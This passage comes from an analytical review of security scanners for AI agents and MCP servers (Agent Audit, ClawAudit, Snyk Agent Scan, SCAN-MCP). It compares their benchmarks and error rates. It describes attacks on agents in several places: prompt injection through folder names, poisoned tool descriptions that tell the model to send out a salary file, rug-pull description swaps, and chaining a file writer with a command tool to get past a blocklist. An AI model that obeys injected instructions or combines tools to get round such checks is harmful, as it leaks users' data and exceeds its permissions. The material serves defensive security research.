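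The `@tool` line marks `total` as a function that the model can call, so the finding starts with a confidence of 0.90. The same call in an ordinary function would start at 0.55. Now suppose another tool searches the price list by running a system command, and first passes the search word through `shlex.quote`, which makes the command line treat it as plain text. The scanner recognises this sanitiser and multiplies the score by 0.20:

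0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

Agent Audit suppresses findings below 0.30, so the developer doesn't see this one. Findings from 0.30 count as information, from 0.60 as warnings and from 0.92 as reasons to block the release. Under these thresholds, the `eval` finding is only a warning unless another adjustment raises it. In the sample report on Agent Audit's package page, the top level starts at 90%, which would include the `eval` finding.

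Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by experiment. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that nine in ten such findings are real.

The scanner's treatment of sanitisers can also hide a real flaw. It counts `isinstance`, which checks a value's type, as a sanitiser. Checking that a value is a whole number before using it is good protection. But if `total` checked only that `expression` was text before running `eval`, an attack would pass, because it is text too. The paper describes using the same factor for every recognised sanitiser, and describes no test of whether the sanitiser suits the sink. If the scanner works as described, this version of `total` would also score 0.18 and disappear from the report.

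Taint tracing doesn't follow data from one function into another. If `total` passed `expression` to a helper function, `compute`, which then ran `eval`, the scanner wouldn't connect `expression` to the `eval`. It might still flag the `eval`, but since `compute` isn't a tool, the finding would start at 0.55 and count only as information. Programmers often move code into helper functions, and doing so here would lower the rating of a serious flaw. Flaws that depend on several tools are even harder to find this way.

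### Agent-Vuln-Bench and an outside test

To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues built Agent-Vuln-Bench, a set of 22 code and configuration samples in which experts had marked 42 flaws. Some samples reproduce published vulnerabilities in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. Others copy patterns from working agents or attacks on MCP settings. A finding counted only if it matched a marked flaw's file and line number.

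Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws (95.2%) and raised 6 false alarms, a precision of 87%. All six came from rules that flagged safe MCP settings. The paper gives recall of 23.8% for Semgrep and 29.7% for Bandit, with no false alarms from either. The conference version also charts recall for each set of samples, which gives these counts:

| Kind of flaw | Flaws | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
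|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and code execution | 19 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| MCP settings and components | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and authentication | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 40 | 10 | 11 |

Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from files the other tools weren't built to interpret. It found four times as many flaws as Semgrep overall, but only about twice as many in the first row, which covers the kind of flaw general analysers are meant to catch.

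Bandit's published figures are inconsistent. The paper lists 11 flaws found and 26 missed, for a total of 37 rather than 42. Finding 11 of 42 would give a recall of 26.2%, not the reported 29.7%. In February 2026, the project's web page, *Security linting for AI agents*, gave results for an earlier benchmark of 19 samples, on which Bandit also had a recall of 29.7%, or 11 out of 37. The team apparently enlarged the benchmark and recalculated Semgrep's score but not Bandit's.

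The error is small and favours a competitor. The benchmark's growth is a bigger concern. Agent Audit's earlier recall of 94.6% corresponds to 35 of 37 flaws. If the original 37 stayed in the set, Agent Audit found all five new flaws and the other two tools found none. The same people wrote Agent Audit's rules and assembled the benchmark, so the high recall may hold only for the kinds of flaw they had in mind.

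Agent Audit scored much lower in an outside test. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on two widely used open-source programs: Langflow, for building agents, and Aider, a coding agent. They pooled its findings with those of AgentFuzz, which attacks a running agent, and their own tool, AgentLens, then checked them by hand. Agent Audit found no confirmed flaws in Langflow and three in Aider. AgentLens found 11 in Langflow and 8 in Aider, and AgentFuzz found three in Langflow and none in Aider. Agent Audit's false alarms included dummy keys in test files, which it reported as real credentials despite its check for test files.

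This comparison isn't neutral either, since Lv and colleagues were testing a rival to their own tool. It also penalizes rules that report a missing safeguard, even though an agent without an approval step may be badly designed whether or not anyone can trigger a particular attack on it. Still, precision on real code will probably be lower than the benchmark's 87%. The project's own scans of nine open-source targets produced 292 findings, 155 of them in the agent toolkit crewAI, but the published list doesn't show how many were real.

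### ClawAudit and the harness

OpenClaw can read a user's files, run commands, control a browser and send messages. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected 180 security reports from OpenClaw's code repository and 162 posts from Reddit. They sorted the problems using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Most concerned access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection or unsafe execution. These are old problems in software, but OpenClaw combines them with a model that acts on text from strangers.

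In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a separate team at the University at Buffalo (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such flaws in OpenClaw's source code. They examined the harness, which they call the runtime. It includes a prompt builder, which assembles the text the model receives; a skill loader; a memory writer; and a permission gate, which decides whether an action may go ahead. All of these run with the full rights of the person who started the agent, and no internal barrier stops a fault in one from affecting the others.

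If the skill loader runs a skill's setup script before the permission gate has checked it, the check comes too late to stop the script. Some flaws don't require the model to misbehave. In one published case, OpenClaw could write a web address for the messaging service Telegram into an error message, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a leak that can happen without the attacker's text reaching the model.

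To decide what to look for, they used STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat. They traced where untrusted data enters OpenClaw, which powerful operation it can reach, and which part of the harness should stop it. They left out weaknesses in audit logs and most denial-of-service attacks, which are hard to see in source code. They also split tampering in two, because hostile text in a prompt and hostile input to a command need different checks. That left five categories. They wrote rules for each in both Semgrep and CodeQL:

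| Category | What a reviewer needs to know | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Can this text safely sit among trusted instructions? | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Can the harness safely execute this value? | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | Will the action stay within its folder, sandbox or size limit? | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | Could this request, log entry or error message leak something? | 13 | 7 |
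| Authentication and authorisation | Does this caller have the right to do this? | 9 | 4 |

Three further Semgrep rules cover web pages, for a total of 47 rules and 30 queries.

One Semgrep rule checks for prompt injection through folder names. OpenClaw may insert the path of the working folder into the system prompt. A folder name can contain a line break followed by an instruction, so whoever named the folder can add to the prompt. The rule looks for text templates containing variables with names such as `workspaceDir`, unless the code passes the text through a known sanitiser. As printed in the paper's appendix, the first part of the rule matches any such template, whether or not the text ends up in a prompt.

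A CodeQL query looks for code that builds a file path from a variable whose name contains a word such as "user", "input" or "filename". It reports the code unless the same function also calls a recognised check, such as `startsWith`, which tests whether a path begins with the permitted folder. A careless check on Ann's folder, `/data/ann`, would also let the agent into Anna's, `/data/anna`, because the second path begins with the first. ClawAudit has a Semgrep rule, `path-boundary-startswith-only`, evidently aimed at this mistake, but the CodeQL query treats `startsWith` as sufficient protection.

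### OpenClawBench

Zhang and colleagues tested ClawAudit on flaws that OpenClaw's maintainers had already acknowledged. They downloaded all 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For each one, they looked for the code change that fixed the flaw and saved the files it altered as they were just before the fix. They dropped 130 advisories whose fixes they couldn't recover and 26 with no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan, which left 446. This doesn't quite match the appendix, which lists a recorded fix for only 365 advisories.

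ClawAudit's rules are based only on the 229 advisories from before 1 April. The other 217 were collected after the rules were final and used for a single test. This guards against rules that only match known flaws, and Agent-Vuln-Bench has no equivalent safeguard.

| Analyser | Recall on 229 earlier advisories | Recall on 217 later advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro, standard rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
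| Semgrep Pro with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL, extended security queries | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The paper summarises the standard analysers' recall as 14–25%, although the lowest figure in its results is 12.2%. Semgrep's standard set has about 2,800 rules, but they miss many vulnerabilities because they look for operations that are common in websites, while an agent's harness does other things, such as loading skills and opening addresses that a model supplies.

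The added rules help most where a flaw follows a recognisable pattern in the code. One example involves symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. An agent allowed to read only one folder can end up outside it by following a link, unless the harness checks where the link leads. Semgrep caught none of the 15 flaws of this kind with its standard rules, and 13 with ClawAudit added. For flaws that let an attacker swap a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it, Semgrep's detection rate rose from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10.

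CodeQL did better than Semgrep at finding missing permission checks. Harness code often puts these checks in a helper function, and the CodeQL queries can recognise a call to the helper anywhere in the surrounding function. Of 77 flaws that let a caller bypass authorisation, CodeQL with ClawAudit found 81% and Semgrep with ClawAudit found 58%.

These recall figures are probably too high, because an advisory counts as found if the analyser reports anything in a file that the fix later changed. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because fixes often move code around, so requiring an exact line match would miss genuine detections. But it also lets a noisy rule score by chance. Some of the benchmark's flaws are blocklists (lists of forbidden items) that lack an entry. The paper says that such code looks the same as correct code unless the reviewer knows what the list should contain. Yet CodeQL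 with ClawAudit scored 8 out of 16 on these flaws, so some of those findings were probably about something else in the same file. Scanning the repaired files too would have shown how many findings went away with the flaw, but the paper reports no such test.

### Thousands of findings in live code

Zhang and colleagues also ran ClawAudit on the full OpenClaw repository as of 5 June 2026, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Outside test files, the Semgrep version reported 3,473 findings and the CodeQL version 3,756. A reviewer checked 25 findings from each version and judged three in each sample to be real, a precision of 12%.

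Only 50 findings were checked, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that were real is wide, from about 6% to 24%. The true share could be even lower, because the sample was spread across the rules, and the rules with the most findings had no real ones in the sample. A finding counted as real if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, which doesn't prove that anyone could exploit it. At five minutes per finding, reviewing the Semgrep list alone would take one person more than seven working weeks.

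Many false alarms arise because the rules rely on names. A variable called `filename` may hold a value that the program itself chose, and a safety check may be in another file that the rule doesn't cover. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three tools that contain the same command-running call. One passes the agent's input to the call, another first overwrites the input with a fixed value, and the third checks the input against a list of permitted commands. A rule that checks only for the call would report all three.

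The six real findings came from six different narrow rules. One flags a sandbox that is off by default, and another flags an authorisation function that lets callers in by default. The broad rules, such as those for risky file writes or for reading data without a size limit, produced many of the findings but none of the real ones in the sample. Zhang and colleagues recommend that teams start with the narrow rules and use the broad ones only alongside further analysis. This would leave a team with far fewer findings to read, but it would also lower the 67–75% recall by an amount the paper doesn't report.

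### Comparing the two tools

A scanner's precision depends heavily on how common flaws are in the code it scans, so Agent Audit's 87% precision and ClawAudit's 12% don't show that Agent Audit has better rules. Suppose a scanner flags 95% of flawed places and 2% of harmless ones. In a benchmark with 40 flawed places and 60 harmless ones, it reports 38 real flaws and about one false alarm, for a precision of 97%. In a large program with 40 flaws among 10,000 places, it reports the same 38 flaws but about 199 false alarms, for a precision of 16%. Agent-Vuln-Bench is like the first case, and a full scan of OpenClaw is like the second.

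Agent Audit's recall of 95% can't be compared directly with ClawAudit's 67–75% because the tests differed. Agent Audit had to identify the right line, which is stricter than ClawAudit's requirement to identify the right file, but its developers chose the flaws. ClawAudit was tested on real flaws, about half of which became public after its rules were final, so it gives better evidence that general analysers miss flaws in agents. However, it covers only one program, and nobody has yet shown that its rules work on another agent's harness.

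The tools also cover different parts of an agent. Agent Audit reads Python and MCP settings but checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns, so it would miss much of what ClawAudit looks for in OpenClaw. ClawAudit has no rules for Python tools or MCP configuration files. Running both would still miss some problems that arise as data passes between functions. Following data through a whole program is possible in principle but can take a long time. On OpenClaw, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, including several that trace data this way, each failed to finish within four hours.

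Even a complete trace of the purchasing assistant's code would not follow the salary file. No line of code carries the file from the file reader to the message sender, because the file passes through the model. Agent Audit could report that the message sender lacks an approval step, and adding one might well stop the leak. But which tools the model combines, and in what order, depends on what it reads during the task.

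## Scanning what is installed on a machine: Snyk Agent Scan

Snyk Agent Scan finds the tools available on a computer and looks for sets that an attacker could exploit together. It doesn't predict which tools a model will combine. The AI security company Invariant Labs released the first version, MCP-Scan, in April 2025. Two months later, Snyk, a larger security company, announced that it was buying Invariant Labs, according to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). Snyk later renamed the scanner and extended it to skills.

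The scanner is mainly for people who run coding agents and other assistants on their own computers, and for the security teams responsible for those computers. Snyk Labs' *Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that developers can install MCP servers through editors such as Cursor without central oversight, so a company may not know which servers its staff are using.

### Finding agents, servers and skills

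Agent Scan looks in the folders where known agents keep their settings, which show the MCP servers each agent uses. It also searches the usual locations for skills. TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, which reproduces Snyk's instructions for version 0.6, lists 14 supported agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw.

An agent may have some settings for the whole machine, others for one user or one project, and more inside extensions. The scanner doesn't cover all of these for every agent. It finds OpenClaw's skills but not its MCP servers. For Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, it finds servers and skills in the user's own settings but not those that come with a project. A developer who downloads a project with its own MCP server could therefore scan the machine without finding that server.

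An assistant that a company built for itself, such as the purchasing assistant, isn't among the 14 either. The company can still give the scanner the location of an MCP settings file or a skill.

### Starting servers and sending data to Snyk

MCP settings contain a command that starts the server if it is local, or a web address if it is remote. They usually don't list the server's tools, so Agent Scan runs the command or contacts the address to get the tool descriptions. But a malicious settings file can contain any command, so scanning the file may set off the attack the user wanted to check for.

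Early in 2026 the scanner ran these commands without asking the user. *Execute First, Ask Never*, by Jonathan Santilli, describes a test settings file whose command sent his computer's name, his username and his current folder to a listener he controlled. The scanner reported only that it couldn't start the server. Santilli, a former Snyk employee, reported this to Snyk in February. Snyk closed the report in April as an accepted risk, reopened it a day later when he objected, and promised that the scanner would ask users before running commands.

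Version 0.6 shows the command or address for each server and asks for permission before contacting it. The user has to judge the command before seeing the scan's results, and can learn little about what a package does from a command that launches it by name. Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar settings inside a sandbox. Scheduled background scans contact remote servers without asking, but they don't start local servers unless someone has turned that on.

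Santilli would prefer a scanner that by default only reads the commands and flags suspicious ones. That would be safer, but it would miss a poisoned description that the server supplies only when it runs. According to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the enterprise version never starts local servers and instead looks them up in a catalogue of servers that Snyk has already assessed. A server that a company wrote for its own use is unlikely to be in the catalogue. The report marks such a server "Discovery only", which means it has no risk assessment and could still be unsafe.

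Agent Scan does some checks on the computer and the rest on Snyk's servers. It sends Snyk details of the agents it found, MCP server settings, tool names and descriptions, and the content of skills. Version 0.6 removes secrets from settings and text before sending them. Snyk says the scanner doesn't store or log what passes through the tools when the agent uses them, so the contents of the salary file shouldn't be sent. But an internal tool's description may still reveal information such as which database holds the payroll. The older MCP-Scan, from Invariant Labs, also gave each user's scans a persistent anonymous identifier, which users could switch off.

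### Checks on single tools and skills

A poisoned tool description contains instructions aimed at the model. For example, the description of a currency converter might include an instruction to read the salary file first and pass its contents along in a field called "notes". The model receives the whole description and may follow that instruction, while the user sees only a currency converter.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the checks in the scanner's older format. Most of them could also flag something harmless:

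| Check | What triggers it | A harmless case that could also trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | A tool description contains instructions that redirect the agent | "Call this tool before quoting any price" |
| Reference to another server | A description mentions a tool from a different MCP server | A currency converter suggests fetching the price list first |
| Suspicious words | A description contains words such as "ignore" or "important" | "It is important to use the ISO date format" |
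| Exposed secret | A skill contains a password or key | A made-up key in an example |
| Unsafe handling of secrets | A skill puts a password or key into the model's input | A skill asks for a temporary test key |
| Changed tool | A description differs from the one in an earlier scan | The supplier corrects a spelling mistake |

Users can add a tool to a list of exceptions. The scanner then shows that tool in green even if it detects a problem, so a green result may mean only that someone once decided to trust the tool.

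Overtly poisoned descriptions seem to be rare in the official MCP registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the source code of 14,353 registered servers with a pattern-based scanner and found none. He puts the upper limit at 0.027% of servers, but his scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. On that smaller base, the upper limit is about 0.09%. The scanner could also have missed disguised instructions.

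At a rate that low, most alarms from even a good detector would be false, but the check still makes sense for servers from less familiar sources, where poisoning may be more common.

### Toxic flow analysis

The checks above would find nothing wrong with the purchasing assistant's web reader, file reader and message sender. Invariant Labs designed toxic flow analysis for this kind of case. Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a security analysis has to consider every possible combination of an agent's tools, because the agent may combine them in any way while it works.

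The analysis builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent could use its tools. It labels each tool with properties such as how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then searches the graph for dangerous sequences and gives each one a score. Invariant Labs says the method can also use records of what an agent has done, but doesn't explain how the method assigns the labels or calculates the scores.

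The scanner's older reports include two kinds of toxic flow. A data-leak flow is a lethal trifecta in which one or more tools fill the three roles. A destructive flow needs only a tool that reads untrusted content and one that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money.

Suppose an agent has 4 tools that read untrusted content, 5 that read private data and 3 that send data out, with no overlap. An attacker needs one of each, so the number of data-leak combinations is

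4 × 5 × 3 = 60.

Twelve tools can form 2¹² = 4,096 sets, counting the empty one. A set is dangerous if it contains at least one tool of each kind, and (2⁴ − 1) × (2⁵ − 1) × (2³ − 1) = 3,255 sets do. The scanner doesn't have to examine all 3,255, since each contains at least one of the 60 basic combinations.

Sixty separate warnings would still be tedious to read and mostly repetitive. The scanner could instead report one data-leak flow and list the tools in each role, which takes 12 entries. It could also group the combinations by sending tool, giving three findings that each cover 20 combinations. This grouping helps with repairs because restricting one sending tool to colleagues' addresses would deal with 20 combinations, while removing one private-data tool would deal with only 12. An older copy of Snyk's instructions includes an option called `--full-toxic-flows`, so the normal report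 was presumably shorter.

The count changes when one tool has two roles. If one of the four untrusted readers is an email reader that is also one of the five private-data tools, the agent has 11 tools. The email reader needs only a sender to complete a leak, because a hostile email can contain instructions to send out the contents of other emails. It forms 3 pairs with the senders, and the other tools form 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations of three, so there are 39 distinct paths instead of 60. The lower total doesn't make the agent safer, since three of the paths now need only two tools.

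Snyk's newer reports may make such combinations harder to see. According to Snyk's *Product Updates* from autumn 2026, the scanning command in its main software now reports risk indicators instead of issue codes. Snyk's summary of version 0.6 mentions scored indicators for exposure to untrusted content, private data and destructive abilities, but not toxic flows, though the list isn't meant to be complete. The enterprise version scores each MCP server from 0 to 1,000 on five such indexes, none of which covers combinations or the ability to send data out. By default, a score of 600 or more raises an issue. If the web reader scored 500 for untrusted content and the file reader scored 500 for private data, neither score would raise an issue, even in an agent that can also send messages.

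### When a description is wrong

Agent Scan relies heavily on what each server reports about its own tools, so an inaccurate description can lead to a wrong label. If one of the three senders were described only as a tool that "saves a draft", although it also sends the message, the analysis would count two senders and miss 20 of the 60 combinations. If it were the agent's only sender, the analysis would find no data-leak flow. An overly broad description causes false alarms. If a tool that can only message colleagues appeared able to reach anyone, the scanner would report 20 combinations that don't lead outside the company.

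A test of another company's scanner suggests how serious the problem can be. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's MCP scanner on recorded sessions, some of which used servers that the researchers had tampered with. The scanner read only each server's advertised list of tools. It flagged 15.9% of the tampered sessions and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its alarms didn't help tell them apart. It missed malicious instructions in unfamiliar wording, as well as changes to a server's code that didn't change the description.

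Cisco's scanner ran offline and matched fixed text patterns, so Snyk's online analysis may recognise reworded instructions better. But no analysis of the description alone can detect a change made only to the code. Monitoring the server as it runs isn't an easy fix either. In the same study, a standard tool that monitors programs' requests to the operating system flagged every session, including the clean ones.

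Nobody appears to have published an independent accuracy test of Agent Scan. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a benchmark of scanners for malicious skills, excludes Agent Scan because the tool's main purpose is different. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) compares five skill scanners, none of them Snyk's. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of several scanners, including Snyk's, on skills in public marketplaces. There was no reliable list of which skills were malicious, so the comparison shows how often the scanners agree, not how often they are right.

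Thoughtworks advises teams to check the false-alarm rate in their own environment before they let the scanner block releases. Snyk supplies a deliberately vulnerable MCP server for demonstrations, but a scanner will probably recognise its maker's example. A better trial would include servers the team knows to be safe and several it has altered, including at least one where it changed only the code.

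### The same tool in two agents

Even an accurate description of a tool may not be enough to label it. *View Agent Tools*, the security company Palo Alto Networks' guide to its own product, distinguishes a tool's underlying code from the "wrapper" through which a particular agent uses it. The wrapper includes the name and description the agent's author gave the tool, the data it points to, and the identity it uses. A tool may run under a shared system account or a special service account, or require the user to log in each time. According to the guide, excessive access and poor handling of credentials often arise in the wrapper rather than in the code.

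A scan of the code for the purchasing assistant's file reader would give the same result at two companies where the tool has very different access. One company points it at a folder of published product leaflets and gives it an account that can open nothing else, so the tool reads no private data and can't contribute to a data leak. The other points it at the whole company drive with an administrator's account, so it can open the salary file.

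The label therefore applies to the tool as one agent uses it. This is a problem for Snyk's catalogue of local servers, because an assessment made in advance can't include the folder or account a customer has chosen. Agent Scan does collect server settings, which may show the folder, but finding out what the account can open usually means checking permissions in another system, such as the company's file store.

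Scanners also need to count combinations separately for each agent. Suppose the 12 tools from the earlier example are all on one laptop, but one agent has the tools that read untrusted content and the tools that send data out, while another has the private-data tools. A scanner that pooled all the laptop's tools would count 60 combinations, but none of them exists unless the two agents can pass information to each other.

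### Bills of materials and repeated scans

Nichols and colleagues propose a standard bill of materials for agents, so that when someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can find the agents that contain it. They recommend connecting each kind of entry to a security purpose, such as tracking known vulnerabilities or checking permissions.

Snyk's AI bill of materials lists the datasets, models, frameworks and MCP servers in an organisation's AI systems, and its separate scanner covers what is on developers' machines. A company needs both to find out, for example, whether an MCP server that its own software uses is also on employees' laptops with different settings.

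The agent as a whole also needs a version, which is hard to define when its parts have separate versions and its memory keeps changing. Nichols and colleagues suggest starting with the parts that can be held constant, such as the source code, software container and settings, and adding standard behavioural tests to show whether two agents still act alike. For the purchasing assistant, the list might record the exact version of the web reader, a fingerprint of each tool description, and the folder and account that the file reader uses. A change to any of these would be a reason to scan again.

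MCP-Scan introduced a check for changed tool descriptions. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) explains that the scanner computes a hash of each tool, a short fingerprint that changes if the description does, and compares it with the hash from an earlier scan. The check is meant to catch a "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until the user has approved it and then swaps in a malicious description. The hash doesn't show whether a change is harmful, and it stays the same if only the code changes. The enterprise version's published risk indexes don't include one for changed tools.

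Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. He classes 40.6% as having changed "silently", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any rewritten description, even if the supplier only tidied the wording, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registry name but moved to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan expects most of these to be routine moves, but neither the registry nor an agent that uses the server can distinguish a move from a takeover.

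The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so his figures don't show how often the tools themselves changed. To find out, a company has to compare the tools on its own machines. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a review at installation could be out of date within a day. Snyk's enterprise installer now sets up regular scans on each machine, which shortens the time between a change and the next scan but doesn't eliminate it.

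Kraishan recommends that agents also record a server's host and the fingerprint of its software package on first use, and alert the user if either changes. For a local server, this can keep the agent using the code the company reviewed. A remote server runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can replace the code without changing the host, package or description.

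## Finding flaws that need several tools: SCAN-MCP

An attacker can get around one tool's restrictions by combining it with another tool. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes text to a file and another that runs commands. The command tool refuses any request that contains a command on its blocklist, such as the one for deleting files. But an attacker can use the file writer to put that command in a file, then ask the command tool to run the file. The deletion goes ahead because the request doesn't contain the blocked command and nothing checks the file's contents.

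Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a scanner that searches the source code of MCP servers for tool chains like this one. It infers what each tool does from the code, whereas Snyk's toxic flow analysis, which also looks for dangerous combinations, relies on labels for installed tools.

### Links that appear in no line of code

Static analysers usually trace data through a call graph, in which each node is a function and each arrow shows one function calling another. The graph for this server has no arrow between the file writer and the command tool, because neither calls the other. Instead, the model or the user calls them in that order at run time, and the text passes between them in a file on disk.

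SCAN-MCP builds a separate graph of tools with two kinds of link. In a data-flow link, one tool produces something that another uses, such as a file or a database record. In an enablement link, one tool creates a condition that another needs.

A chain that Zha and colleagues found in a browser-automation server depends on this kind of preparation. One tool opens a web page, another clicks on it, and a third uploads a file. If an attacker controls the page, opening it and clicking its file-selection button prepares the browser to send a file there, and the upload tool then supplies one from the user's computer. When the researchers reported the problem in a widely used server, the vendor at first considered it out of scope. About two weeks later, an update fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handles file paths.

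### Matching tools to code

SCAN-MCP has to find the code behind each tool before it can look for links. Developers register tools in many ways, such as with a marker above a function, an entry in a settings file, or a branch in a function that handles every request. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which presents another analyser for MCP servers, reports that a manual review of 200 projects found a wide range of registration styles. Existing static analysers often miss these registrations because they look for the explicit addresses that ordinary web applications use.

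SCAN-MCP first searches for common registration patterns and extracts the tools' names. A language model then proposes the function behind each name, and the scanner accepts the proposal only if three things hold:

- The function is in the file that registers the tool, or in one of the project's own files that can be reached from it.
- The surrounding code connects the function to the tool's name, description or list of inputs.
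- The function really appears at the location the model gave.

In the full study, SCAN-MCP couldn't match 9,654 of 90,200 tools (10.7%) to their code, so it left them out. The effect on the search for chains is larger than 10.7%, because leaving out a tool removes every pair that includes it. For example, leaving out one tool from a server with nine removes 16 of the 72 ordered pairs, or 22%.

The next step is slicing, which means extracting only the code that matters for one tool. SCAN-MCP starts from the tool's function and follows its calls to other functions in the same project. It doesn't look inside external libraries, but it records each call to one and the values passed in. In a check of 668 tools, the median slice went only one level of calls below the tool's own function.

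A model then summarises each slice and lists its sources and sinks, using fixed types such as untrusted input, file write and command execution. Because the summary is based on the code, it can correct a tool's misleading description. For example, if a tool described as saving a draft also sends the message, the slice should contain the sending code, unless the message is sent by a remote service whose code isn't in the project.

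The model has to quote the code behind each source or sink, but no program fully checks the quotations. Zha and colleagues compared 2,792 of them with the code and found that 2,618 matched, either exactly or after they standardised the text. They read 38 of the 174 that didn't match by hand, and three pointed to code for an unrelated tool.

### Growth in pairs and the six gates

SCAN-MCP asks a model about every ordered pair of tools on a server: could the first tool's output or side effect feed the second, or make it possible to use? The order matters because writing a file and then running it is a different risk from running it and then overwriting it. A server with *n* tools has

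*n*(*n* − 1)

ordered pairs, since each tool can come before any of the others. Nine tools give 72 pairs, 22 give 462, and 32 give 992. Doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Pairs are still cheap to check. Zha and colleagues found that, on a server with 22 tools, checking each pair cost $0.00041 and took 0.44 seconds. At that rate, checking the 992 ordered pairs among 32 tools would cost about 41 cents and take about seven minutes. Longer chains are much more expensive to check because there are so many of them. The same 32 tools can form 893,792 ordered sequences of two to four different tools. Asking a model about all of them would cost about $1,300 at the measured $0.0015 per chain.

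SCAN-MCP avoids most of that work with six rules, which the paper calls gates:

| Gate | What it requires | In the file-writing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model reports a data-flow or enablement link between two tools | The command tool can run what the file writer saves |
| 2 | The chain starts with a tool that takes untrusted input | The file writer accepts an attacker's text |
| 3 | The chain ends with a tool that can affect the server or expose data to the network | The command tool can delete files |
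| 4 | Links connect the start to the end without repeating a tool | One link connects the two tools |
| 5 | At least one link carries data | The file carries the forbidden command |
| 6 | The chain has at most three links, and so at most four tools | The chain has one link |

The gates are ordinary code, so they always produce the same result for the same labels. But a model supplies the labels and links, and the gates can't restore a link that the model missed. The model also judges each pair of tools from their names and summaries, and receives their code only when it examines a whole chain.

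On a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP recorded 9,871 decisions about pairs, 79% of which were rejections. Zha and colleagues reviewed the links it kept and judged about 98% of them correct. They don't report recall for this step because listing every possible link by hand would be impractical. The paper also labels one of the sample's 20 chain reports as enablement only, but doesn't explain why it passed the fifth gate, which should reject any chain without data flow.

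### Reported and confirmed findings

A flow or chain that passes the checks is a candidate. A model then proposes a demonstration, including the tools to call, the inputs to give them and a visible effect to expect, such as a new, harmless marker file. The candidate then becomes a reported finding, although nobody has run the tools yet. To confirm it, an analyst sets up the server in an isolated virtual machine, calls the tools in the proposed order and checks whether the predicted effect occurs.

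Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 public servers collected between April and July 2025. It reported 27,123 findings, including 8,422 chains (31%). These figures count reports, not confirmed flaws, and some reports overlap. Grouping reports with the same final tool and type of flaw leaves 25,511 groups, including 6,848 groups of chains.

Chains made up 46% of reports about broken access control, where a tool can reach files or functions that should be off limits. They made up less than 8% of reports about servers that an attacker can direct to an address of their choice, an attack that needs only a single tool that fetches any address.

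To check SCAN-MCP's reports, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, matching the collection's mix of marketplaces and programming languages. SCAN-MCP had made 150 reports on these servers, and analysts confirmed 124, a precision of 82.67% (95% confidence interval 76.67% to 88.67%). They confirmed 105 of 130 single-tool reports and 19 of 20 chains. Analysts couldn't confirm some of the other 26 reports because accounts or storage services were missing, so an unconfirmed report isn't necessarily wrong.

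The confirmation rate for chains, 19 out of 20, is uncertain. Even if the reports were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 76% to 99%. They probably aren't independent, because the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, and chains on the same server may share a flaw.

The 100 sampled servers also produced only 20 chain reports, compared with about 83 expected at the rate for the full collection. Servers with at least 50 tools account for 31% of chain reports overall but none in the sample. Chains of three or four tools are also less common in the sample, at 45% compared with about 60% overall. The sample therefore provides little evidence about SCAN-MCP's precision on the largest servers, which have the most pairs.

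### Testing the final tool alone

An apparent chain might be a single-tool flaw with unnecessary steps in front. For example, if an attacker could get a forbidden command past the blocklist by disguising it, the file writer would be irrelevant. To test for this, Zha and colleagues restored the same starting conditions for each of the 19 confirmed chains and tried to produce the effect with the final tool alone, using valid, repeated and encoded inputs. The effect did not occur in any of the 19 cases.

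This is good evidence that the final tool depended on other tools, at least with the inputs tested. It doesn't show that a longer chain needed every tool. Nine of the sample's 20 chain reports involved three or four tools, and the paper describes no test that left out a tool in the middle. A developer deciding where to break such a chain would want to know which steps are essential.

The analyst also confirmed the flaws without an AI model, by calling the tools directly. This shows that the server permits the sequence of calls, but not that an agent would make them after reading a hostile web page. If strangers can use the server, that may be enough for an attack, because they can request the calls themselves. On a private laptop, the owner can already delete their own files, so the danger depends on whether someone else's text can get the model to make the calls.

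### Other scanners on the same 100 servers

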